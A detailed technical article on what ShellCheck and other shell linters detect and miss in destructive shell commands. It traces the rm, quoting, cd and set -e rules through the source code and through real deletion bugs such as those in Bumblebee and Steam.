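# What ShellCheck and Other Shell Linters Catch and Miss in Dangerous Commands

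## What does a shell linter do with a command?

A shell is the program that reads commands on Linux, macOS and similar systems and starts the programs they name. People type commands directly or save them in files called scripts to run later. AI agents also issue commands through an agent harness, which is the software that runs the commands an AI model generates. A shell command can delete all the files on a disk with no confirmation prompt and no undo, and a small spelling or quoting mistake can change which files it deletes.

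A shell linter is a program that reads shell code without running it and warns about patterns likely to be mistakes. The most widely used is ShellCheck, which is free and was started by Vidar Holen in 2012. Its rules have inspired other linters, including an official shell plugin released in November by ESLint (2026), the maker of a JavaScript linter.

### From text to running process

Consider a line of the sort that empties a temporary folder:

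```
rm -rf "$DIR"/*
```

The program `rm` removes files. The option `-r` makes it descend into directories, and `-f` stops it from prompting for confirmation or reporting an error when a file does not exist. `DIR` is a variable, a name that holds text, here the path of the folder. The asterisk is a wildcard that matches every name in that location.

The shell first parses the line, splitting it into words and identifying the role of each. This line has one command, `rm`, with two arguments. The second argument is a quoted variable followed by a slash and a wildcard. At this point, the shell has not yet replaced the variable with its value.

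Next comes expansion, in which the shell replaces variables, wildcards, tildes and embedded commands by their values. It puts the value of `DIR` into the gap first and then looks for files that match the resulting pattern. It leaves out names that begin with a dot, and if nothing matches, it normally passes the pattern on unchanged. What `rm` gets to work with depends entirely on the value:

```
DIR=/srv/cache    rm -rf /srv/cache/a.tmp /srv/cache/b.tmp
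DIR=              rm -rf /bin /boot /dev /etc /home ...
```

In the second case `DIR` is empty, so the pattern becomes `/*`, which matches every visible entry in the root directory. An unset variable has the same effect unless the script turns on the shell option that treats unset variables as errors.

After the shell fills in variables and before it matches wildcards, it splits unquoted expanded values into separate arguments at spaces, tabs and newlines. This step is called word splitting, and the double quotes around `$DIR` prevent it. Without them, a folder named `/srv/old cache` would become two arguments, `/srv/old` and `cache/*`, and `rm` would delete the first and then empty a folder called `cache` in the script's current directory.

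After expanding the command, the shell finds the `rm` program on disk, starts a new process and passes it the finished list of arguments. `rm` receives only the resulting names, not the variable or the asterisk, so it cannot distinguish a list that someone typed carefully from one that an empty variable produced.

When `rm` ends, it returns an exit status, a number that is 0 for success and anything else for failure. Later commands can depend on this status. In `cd "$DIR" && rm -rf ./*`, the deletion runs only if `cd` returned 0. Without a connector such as `&&`, the script normally continues even if a command fails. The exit status is a poor measure of harm, because an `rm` that deletes the wrong folder still returns 0 if it removed what its arguments named. An ordinary user who runs the line with `DIR` empty will probably get a 1, since most of the system's files are protected, but by then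 the user's own files under `/home` may be gone.

### The part a linter works on

A linter carries out only the first of these steps, parsing the text. The text does not contain the value of `DIR`, the files that match, the program that the name `rm` refers to, the user's permissions or the exit status, all of which are determined later.

A linter therefore gets the same input for the harmless run and the ruinous run above. It can report only that the line would delete the system if a variable turned out empty, and whoever wrote the rule decided in advance whether that deserves a warning. The one partial exception is when the script itself assigns `DIR` a fixed value a few lines earlier, because a sufficiently thorough linter can use that value when checking the line.

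### Inside ShellCheck

ShellCheck Wiki's *ShellCheck Dev Guide*, a page for people who want to add rules, describes three stages. A parser turns the text into a syntax tree, the structured form of a command that rules can inspect. The rules then run over the tree, and a formatter prints what they found. Simplified, the tree for the example is:

```
command
  word:  literal "rm"
  word:  literal "-rf"
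  word:  double-quoted [ variable DIR ], literal "/", wildcard "*"
```

The parser issues its own warnings, mostly about syntax. It shows some only if parsing succeeds, since otherwise the suggestion might rest on a misreading, and others even if parsing fails, because they probably explain the failure. The later rules need the syntax tree that parsing produces, so a missing `fi` near the top of a script can hide a dangerous `rm` near the bottom. According to ShellCheck's changelog (2025), suppressing the parse error is "purely cosmetic", and the analysis still goes no further.

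Most ShellCheck rules are short and check one node of the tree at a time, while a smaller group starts from the root and checks the whole script. As an exercise, the guide builds a rule that warns about temporary files named `tmp`. The rule looks for nodes that send output to a file and checks whether the file's name is literally `tmp`. It warns about `> tmp`, `> "tmp"` and even `> "t"'m'p`, because the tree lets a rule put the quoted pieces back together. It does not warn about `> $tmp`, which the guide confirms with a test, because the rule cannot determine whether the variable holds the word `tmp`.

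Many rules concern a single command, such as `rm`. To avoid running each of these rules on every node, ShellCheck extracts the name of each command once, looks it up in a table, and runs the rules registered under that name. It registers rules for a particular shell dialect in a similar way.

Until late 2022, ShellCheck did little more than this. To analyze variables, it relied partly on what Holen called "simplistic ad-hoc algorithms". Version 0.9.0, released in December 2022, added a data-flow engine. It works from a control-flow graph, which maps the orders in which a script's commands can run, including branches and loops. The engine records what can be known at each point in the graph.

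The published type definitions for ShellCheck 0.11.0 show that, for each point in a script, the engine records the variables in scope, where the latest exit status may have come from, and whether execution can reach that point. For each variable, it records the literal text if there is any, whether the value is empty, "clean" or "dirty" (roughly, whether it could do damage without quotes), and whether it is a number. The engine has the full text after `DIR=/srv/cache` but none after `DIR=$1`, because whoever starts the script supplies that value.

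The engine supplies information to the older rules but has not replaced them. According to the changelog for 0.9.0, existing checks would "gradually start using it", beginning with the one about unquoted variables. There is a separate module for rules that run directly on the graph, but Holen (2022), in *ShellCheck.Checks.ControlFlow*, describes it as scaffolding for a work in progress, and its list of rules was still empty in version 0.10.0. For most purposes, ShellCheck still analyzes syntax trees, with some information about values.

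ShellCheck also tends to miss values set outside the file it is checking. Scripts often load their settings from a second file with the command `source`. According to ShellCheck's manual, the program opens that file by default only if the user has also listed it on the command line. The option `-x` removes this restriction. If `DIR` is set in a file that ShellCheck hasn't opened, its value is unavailable to the check.

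### Codes, severities and switches

Each kind of warning has a number, called its SC code. Codes in the SC1000 range come from the parser, and those in the SC2000 range come from the rules that run over the syntax tree. SC2115, for instance, is the warning about an `rm` whose path could become `/*`. Since 2021, the SC3000 range has held warnings about features that the plainer shells lack.

Each warning also has a severity, which from highest to lowest is error, warning, info or style. The level is set in the code of each rule and doesn't measure how dangerous a command is. In the developers' guide, a stray space around the `=` of an assignment is rated an error, although the usual result is a harmless "command not found". ShellCheck Wiki's *Severity* page has had only "TBD" under the heading for how the levels are decided.

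By default, ShellCheck prints messages of every severity, down to style, and the user can set a higher threshold with `-S`. Some checks are off unless the user enables them with `-o`. ShellCheck warns by default about a lower-case variable that the script uses but never assigns. The same warning is optional for upper-case names, such as `DIR` in the example, because by convention these are often set outside the script, where the linter can't check them. Under the default settings, ShellCheck therefore doesn't give this warning if the user forgets to set `DIR`.

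The person who writes a script can also turn off warnings about it. A comment such as `# shellcheck disable=SC2115` turns off that warning for the next command or block, or for the whole file if it comes before the first command. Using `disable=all` turns off every warning. A `.shellcheckrc` file can do the same for all scripts in its directory and subdirectories.

When ShellCheck finishes, it returns an exit status like any other program, and this is what an automated build or a harness would act on:

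| Exit status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | no issues |
| 1 | some issues |
| 2 | some files could not be processed |
| 3 | bad syntax in the call to ShellCheck, such as an unknown flag |
| 4 | bad options, such as an unknown output format |

The exit status does not distinguish one issue from another. It is 1 for both old-fashioned backticks and an `rm` that could wipe the disk. A program that needs to tell them apart has to raise the severity threshold, select specific codes, or read the detailed output, which ShellCheck can provide as JSON.

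ShellCheck covers five shell dialects: sh, bash, dash, ksh and busybox. It picks one from a directive in the file, from the script's first line (the "shebang", such as `#!/bin/bash`) or from the file extension, in that order. The choice can change which warnings appear. The manual's example is `(( area = 3.14*r*r ))`, which gets a portability warning in sh, a warning about decimals in bash, and no warning in ksh, which supports decimal arithmetic. In March 2015, ShellCheck dropped support for zsh, which became the default shell on Apple's computers in 2019.

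### What ShellCheck is for

ShellCheck's README lists three goals: to explain beginners' syntax errors that make a shell print cryptic messages, to explain intermediate mistakes that make a shell behave strangely, and to point out subtle pitfalls that may cause an advanced user's working script "to fail under future circumstances". Destructive commands fall under the third goal. The README's gallery of bad code includes `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`, with the comment "Catastrophic rm", in a group of suggestions for making scripts more robust.

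All three goals concern whether a script does what its author meant, not whether the author should be doing it or whether this user has permission to do it on this machine. A correctly quoted command written to delete a customer database counts as correct under these goals.

Holen (2020) recalls in *Lessons learned from writing ShellCheck, GitHub's now most starred Haskell project* that the program began as a bot in a chat channel about bash. People brought broken scripts to the channel, usually with problems that its list of common questions already covered, and Holen wanted to see how many of those questions a program could recognise without human help. The early ShellCheck ran only on scripts already known to be buggy, once on each, and on Holen's own machine, so an unnecessary warning did little harm. Warnings were at first plain English sentences without codes, and the means to suppress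 them was, in Holen's word, an afterthought. Holen concedes that critics were right to complain that ShellCheck focused too much on newcomers' mistakes and created noise for advanced users.

ShellCheck added warning codes and a way to suppress warnings in version 0.3.0, in January 2014, and its first rules about catastrophic `rm` commands two months later. The latest stable version is 0.11.0, released on 3 August 2025. On 2 December 2026, the *shellcheck* page of Homebrew, a package manager popular on macOS, still listed that version as current and showed about 38,000 installations in the preceding 30 days. In late November 2026, the *shellcheck* page of Debian, one of the main Linux distributions, showed 0.10.0 in the stable release, so two users with up-to-date systems can get different warnings for the same script.

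### False alarms and misses

A linter can be wrong in two directions. A false alarm is a warning about code that cannot cause the harm the warning describes. Take these two lines:

```
uid=$(id -u)
echo $uid
```

ShellCheck recommends quoting `$uid` to prevent word splitting, even though the variable holds the output of `id -u`. That output is the user's number, which contains only digits, so the shell wouldn't split it under its normal settings. ShellCheck has no record of what `id` prints, so the rule treats the value as one that could be split.

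A miss is a harmful command that draws no relevant warning:

```
rm -rf /home/alice/thesis
```

If that folder holds the only copy of Alice's thesis, the command is a disaster. But it contains no variable or wildcard, and its path is not one of the system directories listed in ShellCheck's rules. If the command is checked by itself, ShellCheck will probably report, at most, that the first line does not name a shell.

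## How does ShellCheck recognise a dangerous rm?

ShellCheck has two rules for catastrophic deletion. SC2114 warns when the arguments of a recursive `rm` include a system directory such as `/usr`. SC2115 warns when an argument would become `/`, `/*` or a system directory if the variables in it were empty. A single function produces both warnings, and ShellCheck's documentation illustrates each with a line from a real disaster.

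### The space in the Bumblebee installer

Bumblebee was open-source software for running Nvidia graphics drivers on Linux. In 2011 its install script contained this line, which ShellCheck reproduces on its page about SC2114:

```
rm -rf /usr /lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg
```

The author meant a single path, `/usr/lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg`. The space after `/usr` made the shell pass two arguments to `rm`, which deleted all of `/usr`, where Linux keeps most of its programs and libraries. The bug left machines unable to boot, according to *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, a paper by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues on SaSh, a deeper analyser of shell scripts.

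This case is easy for a linter because the line has no variable or wildcard, so the whole mistake is visible in the text. ShellCheck finds `/usr` in its list of system directories and issues warning SC2114.

The rule has no notion of a stray space, however. Suppose the space had landed four characters later:

```
rm -rf /usr/lib /nvidia-current/xorg/xorg
```

This would also have crippled the system, but `/usr/lib` is not on the list, so ShellCheck's `rm` check would pass the line.

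Some scripts delete a system directory on purpose. A script that builds a disk image may work in a chroot, a directory that programs inside it treat as the root of the file system, where `/usr` is only part of the image. The text of the command is the same whether it deletes that `/usr` or the host system's. ShellCheck's advice for intentional deletions is to put a `disable=SC2114` comment above the line.

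### The empty variable in the Steam script

On 14 January 2015, a user called keyvin opened a report on the issue tracker for Steam, Valve's game store and launcher. The report's title included the sentence "It deleted everything on system owned by user," according to Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened*. Keyvin had moved the Steam folder and then started Steam. Bit-Tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* explained that file permissions protected the operating system, but not the user's own files on any mounted drive. Keyvin's losses included the contents of a 3-terabyte external drive that held the backups, though most of the important files were also in the cloud. Valve said at the time that only a handful of users had reported the problem, according to Kotaku.

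Two lines of a Steam shell script were responsible, with 342 others between them:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
...
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The first line is meant to find the folder that contains the script. `$0` holds the name used to start the script, and `${0%/*}` is that name without its last slash and anything after it. The script tries to enter the resulting folder with `cd` and, if that works, prints the folder's full path with `echo $PWD`. The surrounding `$( )` is a command substitution, which runs these commands in a separate copy of the shell and replaces them with their output, so the path ends up in `STEAMROOT`.

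Lazarek and colleagues trace what happens when someone starts the script from its own folder by its bare name. Using their example path, the two runs compare like this:

```
                  normal start            bare name
$0                /opt/steam/update.sh    update.sh
${0%/*}           /opt/steam              update.sh
cd                succeeds                fails
echo $PWD         prints /opt/steam       never runs
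STEAMROOT         /opt/steam              (empty)
"$STEAMROOT/"*    /opt/steam/...          /bin /boot /dev ...
```

The right-hand column has no slash, so `${0%/*}` leaves the file name unchanged. `cd` can't enter a file, so it fails, `echo` doesn't run, and the substitution returns nothing. The script continues and reaches the `rm` with an empty variable. CIO's *Scary Steam for Linux bug erases all the personal files* reported two other apparent triggers: moving Steam's directories, as keyvin had done, and starting the script with its `--reset` option.

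SC2115 already existed, but it didn't cover the Steam line. ShellCheck's changelog lists the two rules under version 0.3.2, from March 2014, as detecting "some catastrophic" mistakes of the form `rm -r "$empty/"`. The Steam line also has an asterisk after the closing quotation mark. Lazarek and colleagues ran version 0.3.5, the current release when the bug struck, on the Steam script and got no relevant warning. A report on ShellCheck's issue tracker also said that the program did not detect the bug. By version 0.9.0, the test cases for the `rm` check included both the Steam line and the Bumblebee line.

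### The procedure in the source code

This account is based on version 0.9.0, in which the whole function takes about 45 lines (Holen, *ShellCheck.Checks.Commands*). The helper functions that extract options and text come from version 0.7.1 (Holen, *ShellCheck.ASTLib*). The changelog for 0.10.0 lists no change to either rule, and a line-by-line comparison of 0.10.0 with 0.11.0 (Ubuntu, 2025) shows none in the `rm` check, so the procedure very probably still holds for the latest release.

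ShellCheck runs the function on every simple command whose first word is `rm`, anywhere in the script, including inside loops and branches. A full path such as `/bin/rm` also counts, because the lookup ignores the directories in front of the name.

The function then looks for a recursive option, which must be `-r`, `-R` or `--recursive`. The short forms can be combined with other letters, as in `-rf`, and the option can come after the path, since the helper collects everything that starts with a dash until it reaches a bare `--`. Including `-f` makes no difference. If there is no recursive option, the function stops. It also stops if the option is inside a variable, as in `rm $OPTS /usr`, because the helper doesn't count a variable as an option.

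Next, the function checks the arguments one at a time. If an argument contains braces, the function first expands it, so `/{bin,sbin}/$exec` becomes `/bin/$exec` and `/sbin/$exec`, and then tests each result.

If an argument is plain text, quoted or not, the function uses that text as the path. Otherwise it builds a path from the pieces of the argument. Literal text stays, and so does a wildcard, as the character the author typed. A variable turns into nothing at all, and so does a command substitution. For the Steam line this gives:

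```
argument    "$STEAMROOT/"*
pieces      variable      /      *
becomes     (nothing)     /      *
joined      /*
```

The function tidies the result by collapsing repeated slashes and repeated asterisks and dropping a final slash, unless the path consists only of a slash. It then compares the path with a fixed list made from the root directory and 14 others:

```
/bin   /boot   /dev   /etc   /home   /lib   /lib64
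/media   /mnt   /usr   /usr/bin   /usr/local   /usr/share   /var
```

Each of the 15 paths can also end in `/*` or `/*/*`, so an argument can match 45 paths in total. ShellCheck reports SC2114 if the matching argument is plain text and SC2115 if it had to assemble the path from parts such as variables. The SC2115 message includes the path that the variable might produce and recommends `${var:?}` as a guard.

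The function looks for an exact match. It doesn't resolve `..` or work out which directory the script is in, so `cd / && rm -rf *` passes because its argument, `*`, isn't on the list. The list is also designed around Linux. It includes `/home` but not `/Users`, where a Mac keeps people's files, so ShellCheck warns about `rm -rf /home/$name` but not `rm -rf /Users/$name`, although both are equally destructive when `name` is empty. The list also omits some Linux directories, namely `/root`, `/opt`, `/srv` and `/sbin`.

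The function doesn't use the data-flow engine added in the same release. It treats `$D` as empty even if the line above is `D=/srv/cache`, and even inside an `if` that has just ruled out an empty value, so the repaired Steam script still triggers the warning. The 342 lines between the `STEAMROOT` assignment and the `rm` in the original bug don't affect detection either, because SC2115 would warn about the `rm` line whatever value was assigned.

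Both rules have the severity "warning", so setting the threshold to `-S error` to keep only the serious messages turns off both.

### Twelve commands

The verdicts in this table come from tracing each command through the source code described above, not from running ShellCheck. They cover only SC2114 and SC2115. `D` stands for any variable.

| Command | Path that the function tests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
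| `rm -rf /usr` | `/usr` | SC2114 |
| `rm -rf "$D/"` | `/` | SC2115 |
| `rm -rf "$D/lib"` | `/lib` | SC2115 |
| `rm -rf /*` | `/*` | SC2115 |
| `rm -rf "$D"` | empty text | no warning |
| `rm -rf "$HOME"` | empty text | no warning |
| `rm -rf ~/` | `~` | no warning |
| `rm "$D"/*` | none, as there is no recursive option | no warning |
| `find "$D/" -delete` | none, as the command is `find` | no warning |
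| `sudo rm -rf /usr` | none, as the first word is `sudo` | no warning |
| `rm -rf "${D:?}/"*` | none, as the variable has a guard | no warning |
| `rm -rf "${D:-}/"*` | none, as the function accepts `:-` as a guard | no warning |

The third row shows where the rule is most useful. Install scripts often contain lines like `rm -rf "$PREFIX/lib"`, which look specific and safe. If `PREFIX` is empty, the line deletes the system's `/lib`. In the fourth row, `rm -rf /*` contains no variable, but the wildcard means that the argument isn't plain text, so the function takes its second route. The warning is justified, but its advice to guard a variable doesn't apply.

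ShellCheck is right not to warn about `rm -rf "$D"` on the grounds that `D` may be empty, because an empty quoted variable gives `rm` an empty name and it deletes nothing. The danger is that `D` holds the wrong path, which can't be determined from the script's text. ShellCheck also doesn't warn about `rm -rf "$HOME"`, which is much worse because it deletes the user's home directory when `HOME` has its normal value. SC2115 checks only the case where every variable is empty, and in that case the command is harmless. `rm -rf ~/` also deletes the home directory, but the function treats the tilde as an ordinary character instead of expanding it.

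ShellCheck reasonably omits the non-recursive `rm "$D"/*`, because `rm` doesn't delete directories without `-r`. If `D` is empty, the command can remove only loose files in the root directory. But `find "$D/" -delete` would then start at the root and delete everything it has permission to delete, as the Steam line did. ShellCheck's `rm` check doesn't cover `find`, though ShellCheck has several other rules for it.

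The `sudo` row seems to me the most serious gap in the table.

`sudo` runs a command with administrator rights, which bypasses the file permissions that limited the damage in the Steam case. ShellCheck's function for `rm` doesn't run on `sudo rm`, because the first word is `sudo`. It also doesn't run on `env rm`, `command rm` or `xargs rm`. ShellCheck therefore warns about a script that deletes `/usr` as an ordinary user, which would mostly fail, but not about one that does so with `sudo`, which would succeed.

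Up to and including version 0.4.6 (March 2017), the check ignored any `rm` statement that contained a double hyphen. In most commands `--` marks the end of the options, and careful authors add it so that `rm` won't mistake a file called `-r` for an option. Anyone who wrote `rm -rf -- "$D/"*` unintentionally switched off the more important warning. In the 0.9.0 code, `--` only ends the search for options, and the function still tests every argument after it.

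### What the :? guard changes

The remedy in ShellCheck's *SC2115* is a small change to the Steam line:

```
rm -rf "${STEAMROOT:?}/"*
```

With `:?` after the variable name, the shell reports an error during expansion if the variable is unset or empty, and never starts `rm`. Keyvin suggested much the same in the bug report: "you should probably just throw up an error".

The function detects the guard by searching the text between the braces for `:?`. If it finds one, it skips the whole argument. It does the same for `:-` and `:=`, which supply a default value when the variable is empty. It correctly doesn't count `${D?}` as a guard, because without the colon the command stops only if `D` is unset, and an empty value gets through.

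ShellCheck doesn't look at the default that follows `:-`, though, which explains the last row of the table. `${D:-}` supplies an empty default, and people write it in scripts that treat unset variables as errors to let a variable be empty. `rm -rf "${D:-}/"*` can therefore still become `rm -rf /*`, but ShellCheck doesn't give the SC2115 warning because the expansion contains `:-`.

The `:?` guard doesn't work directly on a command substitution. For a line such as `rm -rf "/home/$(whoami)/"*`, ShellCheck recommends storing the output in a variable, then using `:?` on that variable. The advice applies even to commands that seem certain to work, because a system that has run out of processes or memory may fail to start them, leaving the substitution empty.

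The guard protects only against an empty value. If `STEAMROOT` held `/home`, the guarded line would delete everyone's files, and ShellCheck would not warn about it.

### Moving the slash

Lazarek and colleagues found that a trivial rewrite of the Steam script gets past even version 0.11.0. It moves the slash from the `rm` line to the end of the assignment:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)/"
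...
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT"*
```

The script behaves as before. When `cd` succeeds, `STEAMROOT` is `/opt/steam/` and the last line empties that folder. When `cd` fails, `STEAMROOT` is `/` and the last line becomes `rm -rf /*`.

ShellCheck misses this script because the function replaces the variable with nothing and keeps the asterisk, which leaves `*`, and `*` isn't on its list. Adding it would catch this script, but would also produce a warning for every `rm -rf *` and for ordinary lines such as `rm -rf "$prefix"*`. To tell the dangerous case from the others, ShellCheck would have to follow the variable's value from the assignment, through the failed `cd`, to the `rm`, and work out that the variable can hold a lone slash.

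The recommended guard, `"${STEAMROOT:?}"*`, doesn't help here either, because a slash is not an empty value and so passes the shell's test. The script would have to handle the failure where it happens, for example by ending the assignment line with `|| exit 1`, which stops the script as soon as `cd` fails.

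## When does it warn about unquoted variables and unchecked cd?

The two `rm` rules, SC2114 and SC2115, check the path passed to `rm`. A script can pass the right path and still delete the wrong files if the shell splits an unquoted path at a space, or if an earlier `cd` failed and left the script in the wrong directory. ShellCheck has separate rules for these mistakes. They apply to all kinds of commands, so they also cover lines that SC2114 and SC2115 skip, such as `sudo rm -r $dir`.

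The verdicts below come from ShellCheck's documentation and from reading the source code of version 0.9.0, not from running the program.

### A path with a space in it

SC2086 is the warning about unquoted variables. This script deletes whatever folder the user names:

```
#!/bin/bash
dir=$1
rm -r $dir
```

`$1` holds the first argument given to the script. Suppose someone has a folder of photos and a folder of old photos, and runs `./clean.sh "/data/photos old"` to delete the old ones. The path reaches the script in one piece, and `dir=$1` keeps it whole, because the shell doesn't split values in an assignment. It does split the value on the last line:

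```
rm -r $dir       two paths:  /data/photos   and   old
rm -r "$dir"     one path:   /data/photos old
```

Without quotes around `$dir`, `rm` deletes `/data/photos`, the folder the user wanted to keep, and then tries to delete `old` in the current directory. It leaves the old photos in place. ShellCheck reports SC2086 at `$dir` and can add the quotes automatically.

ShellCheck's *SC2086* explains that the shell also treats each piece of an unquoted value as a wildcard pattern. The loop `for f in *; do rm $f; done` can therefore pass `rm` more than one file at a time. If the folder contains a file named `draft *`, the shell splits that name into `draft` and `*`, and the asterisk matches every visible file in the folder.

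The outer quotes in `rm "$(readlink $link)"` don't protect `$link`, because a command substitution starts a new quoting context. Wildcards have to stay outside the quotes to match files, as in `"$dir"/*.c`, because `"$dir/*.c"` refers to a single file with an asterisk in its name.

SC2046 covers the same hazard in unquoted command output, as in `rm $(cat target.txt)`. ShellCheck's *SC2046* recommends quotes if the output is one file name, and a loop that reads a line at a time if there are several, since quotes would turn the list into one long name. Some output needs to be split, such as the `-lssl -lcrypto` printed by `pkg-config --libs openssl`, which a compiler has to receive as two arguments. For these cases, the page suggests disabling the warning or reading the words into an array. ShellCheck has a built-in exception for `seq`, which prints a sequence of numbers.

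### When ShellCheck considers a value safe

For each unquoted variable, the SC2086 rule checks what the data-flow engine has recorded about the value. It gives no warning if the value is an integer, or text without spaces or wildcard characters. If the engine has no record of the variable, the rule warns.

The tests that Holen, in *ShellCheck.Analytics*, includes with the rule show how far this goes:

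| Code | SC2086 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `a=foo\ bar; rm $a` | yes | the value contains a space |
| `a=foo\ bar; a=foo; rm $a` | no | the later assignment replaces the value |
| `x='foo bar'; x && x=1; echo $x` | yes | the later assignment may not run |
| `x=1; if f; then x='foo bar'; exit; fi; echo $x` | no | the script ends on the only path that adds a space |
| `for i in 1 2 3; do echo $i; done` | no | all three values are safe |
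| `for i in 1 2 *; do echo $i; done` | yes | file names can contain spaces |
| `a=; echo $a` | yes | an empty value disappears if it has no quotes |

A value is safe in this sense if the shell will pass it on unchanged, even if it is the wrong value. For example, neither SC2086 nor SC2115 warns about `dir=/usr; rm -rf $dir`, although the same line sets the variable to `/usr` and deletes that directory. SC2086 doesn't apply because `/usr` contains no space, and SC2115 doesn't apply because the command would contain no dangerous path if the variable were empty.

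The engine's record can also be out of date. ShellCheck's documentation gives two causes: a script may change a variable indirectly, or a command that ShellCheck can't identify may be a shell function that changes it. Suppose a script contains these lines, and `load_settings` is a function from a file that ShellCheck hasn't opened:

```
dir=cache
load_settings
rm -r $dir
```

If the function sets `dir` to `old cache`, the last line splits it, but ShellCheck treats the value as `cache` and stays silent.

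SC2248 fills this gap by recommending quotes even around variables that the engine treats as safe. The quotes also protect against a later edit that adds a space to the value. It is off by default, and `-o quote-safe-variables` turns it on.

SC2086 also doesn't warn about unquoted variables in assignments, arithmetic or tests in double square brackets, where the shell doesn't split values. ShellCheck covers some other cases with separate rules, including *SC2048* for `cp $* ~/dir` and *SC2231* for loops such as `for file in ${dir}/*.txt`.

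One exception is riskier. The rule ignores a variable in the position of a command name, where the shell does split the value. People use this to keep a command and its options in one variable:

```
cmd="rm -r $dir"
$cmd
```

With `/data/photos old` in `dir`, this does the same damage as the first script, and SC2086 doesn't warn about either line.

### How a severity threshold hides the warning

Splitting is equally dangerous in a variable and in command output, but ShellCheck gives SC2046 the severity "warning" and SC2086 only "info". Storing the output in a variable first therefore lowers the severity of the same mistake:

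```
rm $(cat target.txt)          SC2046, warning

target=$(cat target.txt)
rm $target                    SC2086, info
```

With `-S warning`, ShellCheck reports the upper version but not the lower one or the photo script. SC2248 has severity "style", so this threshold hides it even if the user has enabled it.

According to ShellCheck's manual, the `-i` option restricts the report to a list of codes. Someone who wants fewer messages without losing SC2086 can keep the default severity threshold and use `-i` to list the codes they want, including SC2086.

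### A cd that fails

SC2164, which ShellCheck introduced in September 2015, warns about a `cd` whose failure the script doesn't handle. ShellCheck's *SC2164* lists misspelled paths, missing directories, missing permissions and broken symbolic links as common causes. When `cd` fails, the shell prints an error, stays in the current directory and runs the next command.

Take `cd build; rm -rf *`, in a script that someone starts in `/srv/site`:

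| Script | `build` exists | `build` is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `cd build; rm -rf *` | empties `/srv/site/build` | empties `/srv/site` |
| `cd build \|\| exit; rm -rf *` | empties `/srv/site/build` | stops and deletes nothing |

`rm -rf *` skips hidden files. When `build` is missing, the unguarded script deletes the site, even though there is nothing to clean up. With `|| exit`, the script ends if `cd` fails and returns the failure status. Inside a function, `|| return` may be better. `cd build && rm -rf *` is also safe.

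ShellCheck reports SC2164, a warning, for the unguarded version. It reports SC2035, an info message about the bare `*`, for both versions, so its exit status is 1 either way under the default settings. With `-S warning`, the exit status is 1 without the guard and 0 with it, if nothing else in the script triggers a warning or error.

SC2164 is silent in these contexts:

- `cd` is on the left of `||` or `&&`
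- `cd` is the condition of an `if`, `while` or `until`
- the script contains `set -e` anywhere

In the contexts with a condition or a connector, the script does something different depending on whether `cd` succeeds. ShellCheck doesn't check that the different thing is safe. It gives no SC2164 for any of these three scripts:

```
cd build || echo "no build folder"
rm -rf *
```

```
cd build && make clean
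rm -rf *
```

```
{ cd build; rm -rf *; } || echo "clean-up failed"
```

If `build` is missing, all three delete the contents of the current directory. In the script with `echo`, the shell prints a message and continues. In the one with `make clean`, the `&&` prevents `make clean` from running, but not the deletion on the next line. The version in braces is the most deceptive because it appears to handle failure. ShellCheck's source code treats everything inside the braces, including the `cd`, as part of the condition, but the shell checks only the exit status of the last command in the group. `rm` runs in the wrong directory and succeeds, so `echo` never runs.

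Nor does a guard help when `cd` succeeds in going to the wrong place:

```
cd $dir || exit
rm -rf *
```

If `dir` is empty, the unquoted variable expands to nothing and the shell runs a plain `cd`, which goes to the user's home directory and returns 0. The script then deletes what is there. The guard satisfies SC2164, and SC2086 reports the missing quotes only at info level. Adding quotes isn't enough, because in bash `cd ""` normally succeeds without changing directory, and the script would then empty the current directory. `cd "${dir:?}" || exit` handles both an empty variable and a failed `cd`.

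In a loop, one failure can spread. This one is meant to tidy every subfolder:

```
for dir in */; do
  cd "$dir"
  rm -f *.tmp
  cd ..
done
```

Suppose it starts in `/srv/site`, which contains `a`, `b` and `c`, and the user has no permission to enter `a`:

```
pass    cd "$dir"             rm runs in     cd .. leads to
a/      fails                 /srv/site      /srv
b/      fails (no /srv/b)     /srv           /
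c/      fails (no /c)         /              /
```

ShellCheck's page on SC2103 describes this drift. This info-level check recommends a subshell, a separate copy of the shell that runs the commands inside parentheses. In `( cd "$dir" || exit; rm -f *.tmp )`, `exit` ends only the subshell and `cd` changes the directory only there, so the loop needs no `cd ..`.

### What set -e changes

`set -e` makes the shell end the script when a command fails. In the simple case, this makes a guard unnecessary, because a failed `cd build` stops the script before `rm` runs. Four months after adding SC2164, in version 0.4.2, ShellCheck stopped giving the warning in scripts that use `set -e`.

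The exemption covers the whole file because ShellCheck computes a single yes-or-no value for whether the script contains `set -e`. In the source for SC2103, the rule doesn't run if this value is "yes". To decide whether `set -e` is active at a particular `cd`, ShellCheck would have to track the order in which commands run and how the script calls each function. SC2164 predates the data-flow engine by seven years and doesn't do this. A `set -e` on the last line of a script therefore turns off the warning for every `cd` above it, even though it has no effect on those commands.

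Even an active `set -e` doesn't always stop a script. Many commands return a failure status on purpose, such as a test for a folder in an `if`, so the shell has to make exceptions. Greg's Wiki, in *Why doesn't set -e (or set -o errexit, or trap ERR) do what I expected?*, calls the rules "extremely convoluted" and notes that they change between versions of bash. One exception reaches inside functions:

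```
set -e
clean() {
  cd build
  rm -rf *
}
if clean; then echo "cleaned"; fi
```

Because `clean` is the condition of an `if`, the shell ignores `set -e` for everything inside the function. If `build` is missing, `cd` fails, `rm` empties the current directory, and the script prints "cleaned". ShellCheck would have reported the unchecked `cd` as SC2164, but the first line of the script turns that warning off.

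The optional SC2310 warning, enabled with `-o check-set-e-suppressed`, catches this case by reporting the call to `clean` in the `if`. ShellCheck's *SC2310* gives the example of a function that copies text files to a backup folder and then deletes the originals. If the backup disk is full, the copy fails but the deletion still runs. The warning also covers functions in `while` and `until` conditions, after `!`, and on the left of `&&` or `||`, at any depth of nesting. Calling the function on its own line, or putting `|| exit` after each command that matters, fixes the problem.

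One of ShellCheck's default style messages, SC2181, can cause this problem by recommending `if mycmd` instead of checking the command's exit status afterwards. A user reported on GitHub that if `mycmd` is a function, following this advice turns off `set -e` inside it. ShellCheck warns about this only if the user enables an optional check.

Command substitutions are another exception. Outside POSIX mode, bash clears `set -e` in the subshells that run them, according to the bash manual as quoted in Advanced Web Machinery's *Function tests in Bash and the errexit mode*. So in `result=$(clean)`, the function again continues after a failed `cd`. The option that enables SC2310 also enables SC2311, which reports functions called in command substitutions.

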